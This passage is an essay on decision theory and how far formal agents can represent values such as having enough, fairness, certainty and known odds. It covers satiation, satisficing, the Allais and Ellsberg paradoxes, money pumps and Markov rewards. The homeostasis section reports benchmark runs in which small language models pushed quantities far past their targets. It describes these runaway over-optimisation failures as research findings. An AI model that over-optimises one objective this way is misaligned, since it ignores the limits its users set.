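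Losing this property is worrying because learning usually consists of narrowing one's beliefs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the lack of a learning theory the largest remaining gap. No one has yet defined regret for these agents in a way that makes learning possible, or proved that any of them can keep its regret low. An agent with the repaired theory can represent the breeder's value, but nothing guarantees that it will learn to act on it.

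Kosoy, who has renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, has sketched such a guarantee. The agent would first run simulations to learn about mathematics and the likely results of its plans, and would then act in the world. Her definition ignores any harm the simulations do, because the agent must experiment freely to learn. This is a serious omission for an agent that thinks some computations should never run, since the theory implies that a sufficiently detailed simulation of torment is real torment.

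Ogren discusses the same conflict. An agent can often tell by rough reasoning that an experience would be terrible, without fully simulating it. But if it is too cautious about simulating the wrong thing, it may not learn enough, so its designers might have to let it disregard whatever happens on one trusted computer.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning. An agent can discover that a program is running, but it cannot become confident that the program isn't running anywhere. Similarly, the breeder can make sure her own two dogs never have a litter, but she cannot check that no puppy anywhere is suffering from the same disease.

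## Is more always better?

Economics has an older and much less controversial principle similar to the monotonicity principle, but about goods instead of computations. A person has strongly monotone preferences if she always prefers to have more of any good, as long as she has no less of the others. For example, if she owns six chairs, she would rather own seven.

Many theorems need only a weaker assumption, local non-satiation. For every bundle of goods x and every distance ε > 0, the person must strictly prefer some bundle within ε of x to x itself. The better bundle doesn't have to contain more of anything. Someone who hates noise can satisfy the assumption by always wanting slightly less of it, as long as some small change would always be an improvement. If goods can be divided finely, strongly monotone preferences are locally non-satiated.

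Local non-satiation excludes two common attitudes. One is moderation, as when a cook wants one spoonful of salt in the soup and thinks either more or less would spoil it. If everything else about her dinner is also as she likes it, she has reached what economists call a bliss point. The other is having enough, where a little more would be neither better nor worse. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exclude neither attitude, because a utility function can give seven chairs a lower number than six, or the same number.

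In *On Inequality* (2015), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that what matters morally is whether each person has enough money, not whether everyone has the same amount. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, explains that "enough" here means reasonable contentment, which may require different amounts for different people. In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. Dividing them equally would kill everyone, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt can accept that a contented person would still enjoy a pay rise, but he denies that the rise matters morally. His ranking of societies, rather than the person's own preferences, therefore violates local non-satiation, because once everyone has enough, no small change in anyone's income makes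 a society better.

### Why economists keep the assumption

The main reason is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. In a competitive equilibrium, everybody buys the best bundle they can afford at the going prices, and demand equals supply. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no reallocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. By this theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if preferences are locally non-satiated and people care only about their own bundles.

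The proof starts by supposing that a reallocation would help one person and harm nobody. The person it helps must get a bundle that costs more than she could spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else must get a bundle that costs at least as much as they could spend. If one of these bundles cost less, local non-satiation would guarantee a slightly different bundle that was still affordable and strictly better, and its owner would have bought that. The new bundles together therefore cost more than everyone's combined budgets, which equal the price of all the goods. But a reallocation can only redistribute those same goods, so this one is impossible.

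The argument fails if one person is sated. Suppose Ada has 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, and Bert has 2 of rice and 8 of beans. Ada needs 4 kilos of each and is indifferent to anything above that. Bert always wants more, and his utility is the product of his two amounts. If rice and beans cost the same, Ada can trade Bert 3 kilos of rice for 3 of beans, which leaves them both with 5 kilos of each. Neither can afford anything better, and nothing is left over, so this is a competitive equilibrium.

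| | Ada's rice and beans | Bert's rice and beans | Does Ada have enough? | Bert's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | No | 16 |
| After trading | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | Yes | 25 |
| After a gift | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 | Yes | 36 |

Yet if Ada gave Bert a kilo of each, he would be better off and she would be no worse off. At a price of 1 per kilo, her new bundle would cost 8 of the 10 she could spend, and his would cost 12. The total is still 20, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. Without local non-satiation, we can prove only the weaker result that no reallocation could make both of them strictly better off.

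Sometimes there is no equilibrium. *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium* (Border, 2017) gives an example with two people who each start with one unit of each of two goods. The first dislikes both goods, and the second wants as much of both as possible. If the goods have the same positive price, the first wants to hold nothing and the second can afford only two of the four units. If one good is cheaper, the second spends everything on it and the other goes unsold. If a good's price falls to zero, the second wants an unlimited amount of it.

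An economist could reply that Ada isn't sated, because she could spend her surplus on something else or enjoy giving it to Bert. The first point is fair, since money buys so many things that few people have enough of all of them. But if Ada enjoys giving to Bert, her welfare depends on what he eats, which violates another of the theorem's assumptions, that she cares only about her own bundle. In any case, the theorem gives economists a reason to assume non-satiation when they model markets, but it doesn't give Ada a reason to want more rice.

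### Aiming for the right amount

A utility function with a peak seems to be the natural patch. If t is the target, u(x) = −(x − t)² is highest when x = t and falls on either side. When the outcome is certain, this represents moderation exactly. When it is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ², the expected utility is

E[u] = −(μ − t)² − σ²

An agent that is on target on average can therefore still do better by reducing the variance.

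Suppose a gardener mixes plant feed that needs exactly 100 litres of water. She measures the water with a dipstick whose readings are typically off by a litre (a standard deviation of 1). If she averages n independent readings and adjusts the water accordingly, the remaining variance is 1/n and her expected utility is −1/n. A second reading raises it from −1 to −0.5. The hundred-and-first adds only about 0.0001, but every further reading adds something. If her utility depends on nothing else, no number of readings is best, and she has the same problem as Nora with her endlessly postponed operation.

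She can stop if her utility function also counts her time. If each reading lowers her utility by c, the best number of readings is about 1/√c, so she takes a hundred when c is 0.0001. The benefit of each further reading shrinks quickly, so even a tiny c eventually makes her stop. But the utility function has to include everything she might sacrifice for certainty. If it leaves out the neighbour's sleep, for example, she will run a noisy pump through the night to keep measuring.

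A plateau, where utility rises up to a threshold and then stays flat, suits Ada better than a peak, but uncertainty causes a different problem. Suppose the gardener's plants need at least 100 litres and extra water does no harm, so her utility is 1 if there is enough water and 0 if not. If she fills the tank until a single reading shows 100 litres, the chance that there is enough is about 50 per cent. At a reading of 102 it is about 98 per cent, and at 103 about 99.9. She places no value on the extra water, but she always has some reason to add more. Ada's fifth kilo of rice likewise becomes valuable to her as soon as she thinks that guests might come. Someone who says she has enough but keeps saving may be unsure how much she will need.

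### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The gardener could decide that a typical error of a tenth of a litre is acceptable and stop after a hundred readings, without working out what her time is worth. Simon thought satisficing was how people manage to make decisions at all, given their limited time and ability to calculate.

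The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1984 that an act can be right because its outcome is good enough, even if the agent knows of a better option. This view fits some ordinary moral judgments. John Turri points out in *Satisficing* that giving away 50 per cent is clearly better than giving away 5 per cent, but common sense does not require it.

But the rule also permits choosing a worse outcome for no reason. Suppose ten people are in the sea, saving six counts as good enough, and a lifeboat is about to pick up all ten. On a simple satisficing view, a man on the shore may radio the crew to turn back after the sixth, even though doing nothing would be easier. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. He also rejects versions that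 consider the agent's own sacrifice. A permission to avoid sacrifices could easily let the man make his call if he ran the nearest hotel and would sleep less with four more guests.

One reply for satisficers is to raise the standard for what counts as good enough. In a case by Tim Mulgan, Mary faces a runaway trolley and can throw a heavy sandbag, throw a lighter one or shoot a man called Bob. Throwing the heavy bag has the best result, and shooting Bob is at least as good overall as throwing the lighter bag. Mulgan argues that if throwing the lighter bag is good enough, then so is shooting Bob. Turri replies in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* that only throwing the heavy bag is good enough. This rightly rules out shooting Bob, but here "good enough" means the best available. A satisficer who sets the standard this high in every such case has gone back to maximising, and one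 who does so only in some cases needs to explain why.

A more promising reply applies the standard to effort instead of outcomes. Perhaps people only have to make a certain amount of effort, but must do as much good as they can with it. The man on the shore then has to leave the lifeboat alone, since sending it back takes more effort and saves fewer people. Somebody who gives 5 per cent may have done enough, but must not waste the money. This keeps much of the appeal of satisficing, but no longer represents the idea that an outcome can be good enough in itself.

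Another weakness of satisficing, as a design for a formal agent, is that it sets no upper limit on what the agent does. Under a rule that accepts any error below a tenth of a litre, the gardener may stop after a hundred readings or go on to take a million.

### Language models with one target and two

Animals need to keep things such as food, water and warmth within limits, a process biologists call homeostasis. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) tested whether artificial agents could do the same. In one test, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid for 400 steps and lost points for having eaten too little or too much. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini scored −92.75, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random (−90.75) and far below a set of handwritten rules (8.20). Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms scored about as badly as the random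 agent, even after a million steps of training. The language model could find its way around, because in a grid that simply rewarded eating it scored 19.95, about the same as the handwritten rules (19.90). But it had only one trial on each task.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and kept only the numbers. It tested GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on several tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, then chose how much to consume. In the simplest task, it had to keep one level near a target despite random changes between −5 and +3. Each unit consumed earned 1 point and raised the level by 1. Whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

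Both models usually managed this. But when they had two independent levels to control, both models repeatedly pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then added to the second at almost every step until that level was 227 units too high. In another run, it added 15 units, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, which earned 325 points but came with a penalty of about 110,000.

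Another task had no upper targets but rewarded balance. At each step, the model could divide ten units between two totals, each with diminishing returns, and it lost points if the totals drifted apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but gave everything to the first total from step 11 on. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. An even split would have earned about 337 points from the harvest instead of about 254, and the imbalance penalty at the last step alone was 460. Telling the models to balance the two totals helped, but some runs still failed.

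The models did not always take too much. In a task with a renewable stock, GPT-4o mini settled into harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, though it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing a full stock.

In these tests the rewards represented "enough" correctly, and the models were given the numbers. So an agent may not act on a value even when its reward represents that value. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. *BioBlue* presents selected runs and no overall failure rates, so it is unclear how common the failures were. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

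Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may be partly responsible. If developers add up weighted scores for different objectives, the best policy is often to put everything into whichever objective adds most to the total per unit. With diminishing returns for each objective, a balanced policy would score higher. They have not tested this explanation. A later version of *BioBlue*, from 2026, emphasises a different explanation, that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. This fits the harvests in rotation and the additions that grew by five each time, which look more like a continued number sequence than a growing desire for more. It does not explain why the models failed so rarely when they had only one target.

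## Can an expected-utility maximiser value fairness, certainty and known odds?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow an agent to value moderation or having enough, because a utility function can have a peak or a plateau. They are much more restrictive about values that concern chances. Under the independence axiom, a lottery is worth exactly the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so an agent can't care about any property of the lottery as a whole. Yet many people want everyone to have a fair chance, will pay extra for complete safety, or avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

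### One treat and two children

A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She thinks it equally good for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. Mark Machina uses this case in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat and B the outcome in which Benjamin does. The mother is indifferent between them, so A ~ B. By independence, she must remain indifferent when she mixes each of them equally with B:

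½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is B, so the toss is exactly as good as giving the treat to Benjamin. If each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss has a utility of ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1.

The conflict is sharper if she is not quite indifferent. Suppose Abigail would enjoy the treat slightly more, so that giving it to her is worth 1 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 0.98. The toss is then worth 0.99, so an expected-utility maximiser gives the treat to Abigail. If there is a treat every day and the numbers stay the same, Benjamin never gets one.

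The economist Peter Diamond had raised the problem in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who argued that society should maximise the expected sum of people's utilities. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely. One policy gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0 in both states. Another does the same in one state and the reverse in the other. The expected sum is 1 under either policy, but Diamond preferred the one that gives the second person a chance. He was willing to accept the axiom for an individual's choices about her own life, but not for choices between people.

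A defender of expected utility might say that the coin matters only because it prevents quarrels, which is an outcome a utility function can count. But the mother could toss the coin in secret, so that the children would behave the same way whether or not she had tossed it. If she still thinks the toss is better than picking a child, she cares about the chances themselves.

### A certain million

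Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the dollar version that Gustafsson (2022) gives in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person makes two choices, first between a sure million and a gamble, then between two long shots. A draw from 100 numbered tickets can settle all four lotteries:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
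| Gamble | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| 11 per cent chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5M | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people take the sure million over the gamble, although the gamble is worth $1.39 million on average. They also take the 10 per cent chance of $5 million over the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Taking the sure million requires

u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0), so 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

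Taking the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires

0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0), so 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1M).

These contradict each other no matter how much the person values money, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the choices. A utility function in which the second million adds less than the first can favour the sure million, but it must then also favour the 11 per cent chance.

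The statistician Leonard Savage made the same two choices when Allais put the problem to him. He later laid the lotteries out by ticket, as in the table, and changed his mind. Within each pair, both lotteries pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only tickets 1 to 11 can matter, and on those the two pairs are identical. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake. Allais disagreed, because he thought a person may reasonably value security itself, which the sure million offers completely and neither long shot offers at all.

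### How many people choose this way?

The pattern is less common than its fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko re-analysed earlier experiments. In their final count, given in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), 38 of 81 experimental designs showed Allais's pattern, 27 showed no systematic violation and 16 showed the reverse, in which people take the gamble and then the 11 per cent chance.

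The size of the prizes makes a large difference. In Dutch studies, 34 per cent of a representative sample made Allais's choices when the prizes were imaginary millions, but only 19 per cent did so for small real payments. Presentation matters too. In an American experiment with imaginary millions, 44 per cent made Allais's choices, but only 11 per cent did when the experimenter described the same lotteries in stages, which makes the common part easier to see. So some of these choices are probably mistakes of the kind Savage thought he had made.

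Researchers disagree more about a related pattern, the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect in 59 per cent of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 10 per cent.

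Random errors could produce this result even if nobody violates independence. Suppose a woman prefers the sure $3,000 but, because of errors, picks it only 80 per cent of the time. In the scaled-down choice, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, so errors of the same size reverse her preference more often. If her errors follow a normal distribution, she picks the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 about 58 per cent of the time. She will show the common-ratio pattern in about 33 per cent of trials and the reverse in about 12 per cent. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic common-ratio preference.

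*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) replies that errors can distort valuations too. It proposes a stricter choice-based test, which counts people as preferring an option only if they choose it more than half the time. The woman who makes random errors passes, because she picks the $3,000 option more than half the time in both cases. On this test, 41 per cent of the 143 designs still show the common-ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In the newer data from McGranaghan's team, the figures are 10 per cent each way, which suggests that earlier experimenters tended to choose amounts and odds that produce the effect. That team's follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), reports that people's choices over a wider range of lotteries do not fit the leading alternatives to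 expected utility either.

A framework can exclude a value even if only a minority holds it, so whether these people stand by their choices matters more than how many of them there are. In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants arguments for and against the axiom, and many went on violating it. For them, at least, the desire for certainty is not simply a mistake that an explanation would correct.

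### An urn with unknown odds

In Allais's problem everyone knows the odds. Daniel Ellsberg described a case in 1961 where nobody does. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 on certain colours:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
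| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose odds they know, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. But no probability q of drawing black fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies q < ⅓. The chance of red or yellow is 1 − q, so preferring black or yellow implies ⅔ > 1 − q, or q > ⅓.

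Gustafsson shows that the choices violate independence in the same way as Allais's. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow: nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. An expected-utility maximiser ignores this shared payoff, but it matters to someone who wants to know the odds, because winning on yellow as well as black turns an unknown chance into a known one.

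### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

The simplest fix is to redescribe the outcomes to include how the treat was allocated. If the mother picks Benjamin, the outcome includes an unfairness to Abigail, who never had a chance, but this unfairness is absent if Benjamin wins a fair toss. There are then four outcomes instead of two. Suppose that either child getting the treat is worth 1 if the mother decides and 1.2 if a fair toss decides. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.2, so the mother can prefer it to picking either child without violating independence.

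Allais's choices also fit expected-utility theory if the outcomes include regret. Let u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 0.9 and u($5M) = 1. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.1, slightly more than the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which is worth 0.099. Without regret, the gamble would also be worth slightly more than the sure million, 0.901 against 0.9. But someone who ends up with nothing after refusing a certain million may feel much worse than someone who loses on a long shot. If ending up with nothing after that refusal is worth −0.2, the gamble is worth 0.899, less than the sure million.

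As with Nora's circular preferences, the axiom rules nothing out if every difference between outcomes counts, even whether Benjamin gets the treat on a Monday or a Tuesday.

The philosopher John Broome, who defends redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991), answers that two outcomes are distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A fair toss and an arbitrary decision differ in a way that can justify a preference, because the arbitrary decision gives Abigail a complaint and the toss doesn't. The day of the week gives nobody a complaint. This rule gives the axiom content again, but it depends on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which the mathematics can't supply. Relying on that judgement seems acceptable for fairness, where most people can say what the relevant difference is, but less clearly so for regret. Some people would say that a sensible person doesn't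 let regret over a lost million affect her, and Broome's rule can't be applied to regret until someone settles whether they are right.

Redescription also requires comparisons that are hard to understand. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that is certain to yield a particular outcome. But "Benjamin gets the treat by winning a fair toss" can't be certain in advance, since a toss he was sure to win would not be fair.

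Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, make one kind of redescription precise by including in each outcome what would have happened under each of the other options. They prove that preferences over these enlarged outcomes can satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that a regret formula from the 1980s, a special case of their theory, can fit the common-ratio choices. However, the decision-maker must rank some policies that nobody could carry out, such as treating exactly those patients whom a drug would save.

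One of their examples concerns a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. Of 42 defendants, the police would rearrest 7 before trial if she released them all, and 6 if she demanded bail from them all. If what a defendant would do on release is independent of what he would do on bail, demanding bail prevents 6 rearrests and causes 5 others. A judge who thinks a rearrest she caused is twice as bad as one she failed to prevent should release them, because causing 5 is then worse than failing to prevent 6. An ordinary utility function that counts only rearrests would recommend bail.

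The judge's value is coherent, but she may be unable to act on it. If bail causes no rearrests and prevents just one, the totals are still 7 and 6, but she should demand bail. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done under both decisions, so ordinary data on rearrests can't show which case she is in, however much of it she has. Koch and colleagues identify a class of utility functions that avoids this problem, those that add up a separate term for each possible result, but the judge's isn't one of them. Redescribing outcomes also doesn't always make preferences look orderly from the outside. Someone who avoids regret may rank the enlarged outcomes transitively and still make circular choices between amounts of money (A over B, B over C and C over A), because what she would regret depends on what she turned down.

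### Giving extra weight to the worst results

Lara Buchak's patch, from *Risk and Rationality* (2013), leaves the outcomes alone and changes how the agent combines them. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃, and let p₂ be the chance of getting at least x₂ and p₃ the chance of getting x₃. The risk-weighted expected utility of the lottery is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

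The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well, and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less unless they are nearly certain. With this r, the value of a lottery is the expected utility of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

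This fits Allais's choices without any regret. Let r(p) = p², u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 2:

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 | 0.9901 |
| 11 per cent chance of $1M | 0.11² · 1 | 0.0121 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5M | 0.10² · 2 | 0.02 |

Any value of u($5M) between 1.21 and 2.99 would produce the Allais preferences. Lowering the chance of winning at least $1M from 100 to 99 per cent reduces its weight by almost two percentage points, while lowering it from 11 to 10 per cent reduces its weight by about a fifth of a percentage point.

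Buchak's theory can't represent the mother's preference, however. Let v be the utility of either child getting the treat. Then

REU(toss) = v + r(½)·(v − v) = v,

which is the value of giving the treat to Benjamin, whatever r may be. The function r can only weight differences between outcomes, and here there are none. If Abigail's enjoyment makes one outcome worth 1 and the other 0.98, things are worse, because giving the treat to Abigail then stochastically dominates the toss. Every theory that respects stochastic dominance over these two outcomes, including Buchak's, has to recommend it. The mother needs redescription, or else a rule that looks at each child's chances separately.

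Buchak's treatment of certainty faces a different difficulty, because its advice depends on how much of life counts as one lottery. Suppose a coin toss adds 2 to a woman's utility if she wins and subtracts 1 if she loses. With the risk function r(p) = p², the toss is worth −1 + ¼ · 3 = −0.25, so she declines. But a hundred such tosses together are worth about 41.5, so she should accept them as a package. Most people take many risks in a lifetime. If she judges each choice as part of all the others, she will behave much more like an expected-utility maximiser, and her concern for safety will affect mainly the few risks that are large compared with the rest.

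### Planning for the worst odds

Buchak's formula needs a definite probability for each outcome, so as it stands it doesn't fit Ellsberg's choices. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a worst-case rule like the one infra-Bayesian agents follow. Under this rule, an option's value is its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the set contains every proportion from no black balls to 60, and that utility equals money. The bet on red is worth $33.33 whatever the proportion, while the bet on black is worth nothing in its worst case, with no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth $33.33 in its worst case, with no yellow balls, and the bet on black or yellow is always worth $66.67. The agent therefore makes Ellsberg's choices. She would make the same choices if she were less pessimistic and sure that there were between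 20 and 40 black balls, because the four bets would then be worth $33.33, $22.22, $55.56 and $66.67 in their worst cases.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms that require independence only when options are mixed with something whose value doesn't depend on the unknown odds. Other mixtures can improve an option by hedging. If the agent knows nothing about the proportion of black to yellow, a bet on either colour is worth nothing. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between the two colours, she wins with a probability of one third whatever is in the urn, so the toss is worth $33.33.

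This resembles the mother's coin, except that the toss here protects the agent from unknown odds, and the mother faces none. Giving the treat to either child has value v under every distribution, so the worst case is v with or without a toss, and the rule can't explain why she prefers to toss. It can't explain Allais's choices either, because when the odds are known, the set contains a single distribution and the rule reduces to expected utility.

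Worst-case planning can also be very cautious. An agent with the widest set of probabilities would pay nothing for a bet on black or a bet on yellow alone, though she would pay up to $66.67 for the two together. A narrower set makes her less cautious, but somebody has to justify its boundaries, and she adopted a set in the first place because nobody could justify one exact probability.

### Paying for chances one already has

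Buchak, Gilboa and Schmeidler openly give up independence. The main objection is that an agent who does so can be exploited. Gustafsson constructs a money pump that works against anyone with Allais's preferences.

Suppose a woman holds a ticket that gives her the 11 per cent chance of $1 million if a coin lands heads and Allais's gamble if it lands tails. An exploiter announces that after the toss, but before anyone draws a number, he will offer her a swap for $2. After heads, he will give her the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in place of the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. After tails, he will give her the sure million in place of the gamble. She prefers what he offers in both cases, and $2 hardly matters at these stakes, so she would accept either swap.

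Before the toss, her ticket gives her a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. If she makes whichever swap the exploiter offers, her chances before the toss are the same, but she will be $2 poorer. The exploiter then offers to go away for $1 if she pays before the toss. She can foresee that she will otherwise pay $2 for the same chances, so she pays the dollar, even though she could have had those chances for nothing by refusing every offer.

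The same scheme works on people who make Ellsberg's choices. Suppose a ticket gives a bet on red or yellow if a coin lands heads, and a bet on black if it lands tails. Whatever the colour of the ball, the ticket wins $100 with probability one half. Such a person will pay to switch to black or yellow after heads, and to red after tails. The ticket with both swaps also wins with probability one half.

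The argument needs few assumptions about attitudes to risk. It requires that she prefer more money to less when the chances are the same, which Buchak also accepts. It also requires that she predict her own later choices and reason backwards from them, and that what she should choose after the toss depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this last condition decision-tree separability, and most of the replies concern it.

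### Keeping to a plan

Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best of what remains. Sophistication protects her from many schemes, but here it only reduces what she pays from $2 to $1. She can defend paying the dollar as a reasonable way to avoid a choice she knows she would make, as when a smoker pays someone to hide his cigarettes. But the smoker thinks his later choice would be a mistake, while she approves of her preferences both before and after the toss, so her payment is harder to justify.

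A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it. She decides before the toss to refuse every swap, does refuse, and pays nothing. Machina defended something close to this in 1989, arguing that the usual arguments against violating independence assume a version over time of the "very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), which quotes the remark, calls his argument "quite compelling". Someone who thinks that the parts of a lottery can't be valued separately has no reason to ignore, after the toss, what she would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

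Gustafsson answers that every way of being resolute has its own problem. If the woman refuses the sure million after tails while still preferring it, she acts against her preference. If she changes her preferences to suit her plan, she seems to concede that something was wrong with the old ones. She might instead care about keeping to the plan, and include this in the description of the outcomes. But Gustafsson asks why she should care about it after the toss, when her reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and he thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. He acknowledges that ruling out such concern substantially restricts what people may prefer and goes beyond a purely formal theory. Broome's defence of redescription needs a similar restriction.

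Such a restriction counts against Allais's choices much more than against the mother's. Suppose again that the treat is worth 1 if Abigail gets it and 0.98 if Benjamin does. The mother tosses the coin and Benjamin wins. If only the future matters, she should now give the treat to Abigail anyway, and she might even pay a neighbour beforehand to hold her to the result. Hardly any mother would need to do this, because Benjamin won the treat fairly, and that is still a reason to give it to him after the toss. In Machina's telling, the child who loses asks for another toss, arguing that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away, and she tells him that he has had his chance. The toss has changed what each child can fairly claim, so she can keep to the result without being attached to a plan for its own sake.

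The woman with the Allais ticket has no such reason. After tails she can have a million dollars for certain, and nobody has a claim on her to take the gamble instead. She must either go against her present desire for safety or accept that she may sometimes pay for chances she already has. Paying is not obviously irrational, though. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if someone values a safe prospect for itself, and not only for what it may lead to, such arguments can't show that she has served her own ends badly. The woman's actual loss may also be small, since few people meet an exploiter who knows their preferences and controls a suitable sequence of lotteries.

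### Risk aversion about a total reward

Reinforcement learning with Markov rewards excludes even ordinary risk aversion, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow. Suppose an agent prefers a guaranteed total reward of 5 to a 50 per cent chance of 11, although the gamble's expected total is 5.5. Decision theory can easily represent this preference by having the agent maximise the expected value of a function of the total that rises less and less steeply, such as its square root.

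Skalse and Abate asked whether a second Markov reward could represent risk aversion about the total of the first. Suppose the discounted totals of two Markov rewards, G₁ and G₂, rank all conceivable histories in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. The totals then differ only in unit and starting point, so both rewards lead to the same attitude to risk. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the standard risk-averse functions, such as the logarithm, of a non-trivial total.

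Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its total undiscounted reward, and can take either 5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 11. If it has collected nothing so far, the sure reward gives it √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble ½√11, or about 1.66, so it takes the sure reward. If it has already collected 100, the sure reward gives √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble ½√111 + ½√100, or about 10.27, so it gambles. The right choice depends on how much the agent has collected, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

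The theorem covers every conceivable history, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If an environment never returns to the same state, the current state can indicate the total so far, and a Markov reward can then express any attitude to risk. But Skalse and Abate point out that a designer would need to know the environment in detail to write such a reward, and that it would stop working as intended in a different one. The designer could instead add the running total to the description of each state. A task with 50 states and 100 possible totals would then have 5,000 states, and more if rewards are discounted, because the agent must also track how much time has passed.

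A single Markov reward also can't generally represent a preference for fair chances. Suppose an agent gives one treat a day to either Abigail or Benjamin, and a separate reward for each child counts the treats that child gets. A designer could rank policies by the lower of the two children's expected totals. Always choosing Abigail then scores 0, because Benjamin gets nothing, while a daily coin toss scores much higher, because each child can expect half the treats. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward ranks policies in this way, unless one of the separate rewards has the lowest expected total under every policy. With a single reward, the daily toss is worth the average of always choosing Abigail and always choosing Benjamin, so if those two policies are equally good, the toss can't be better than either.

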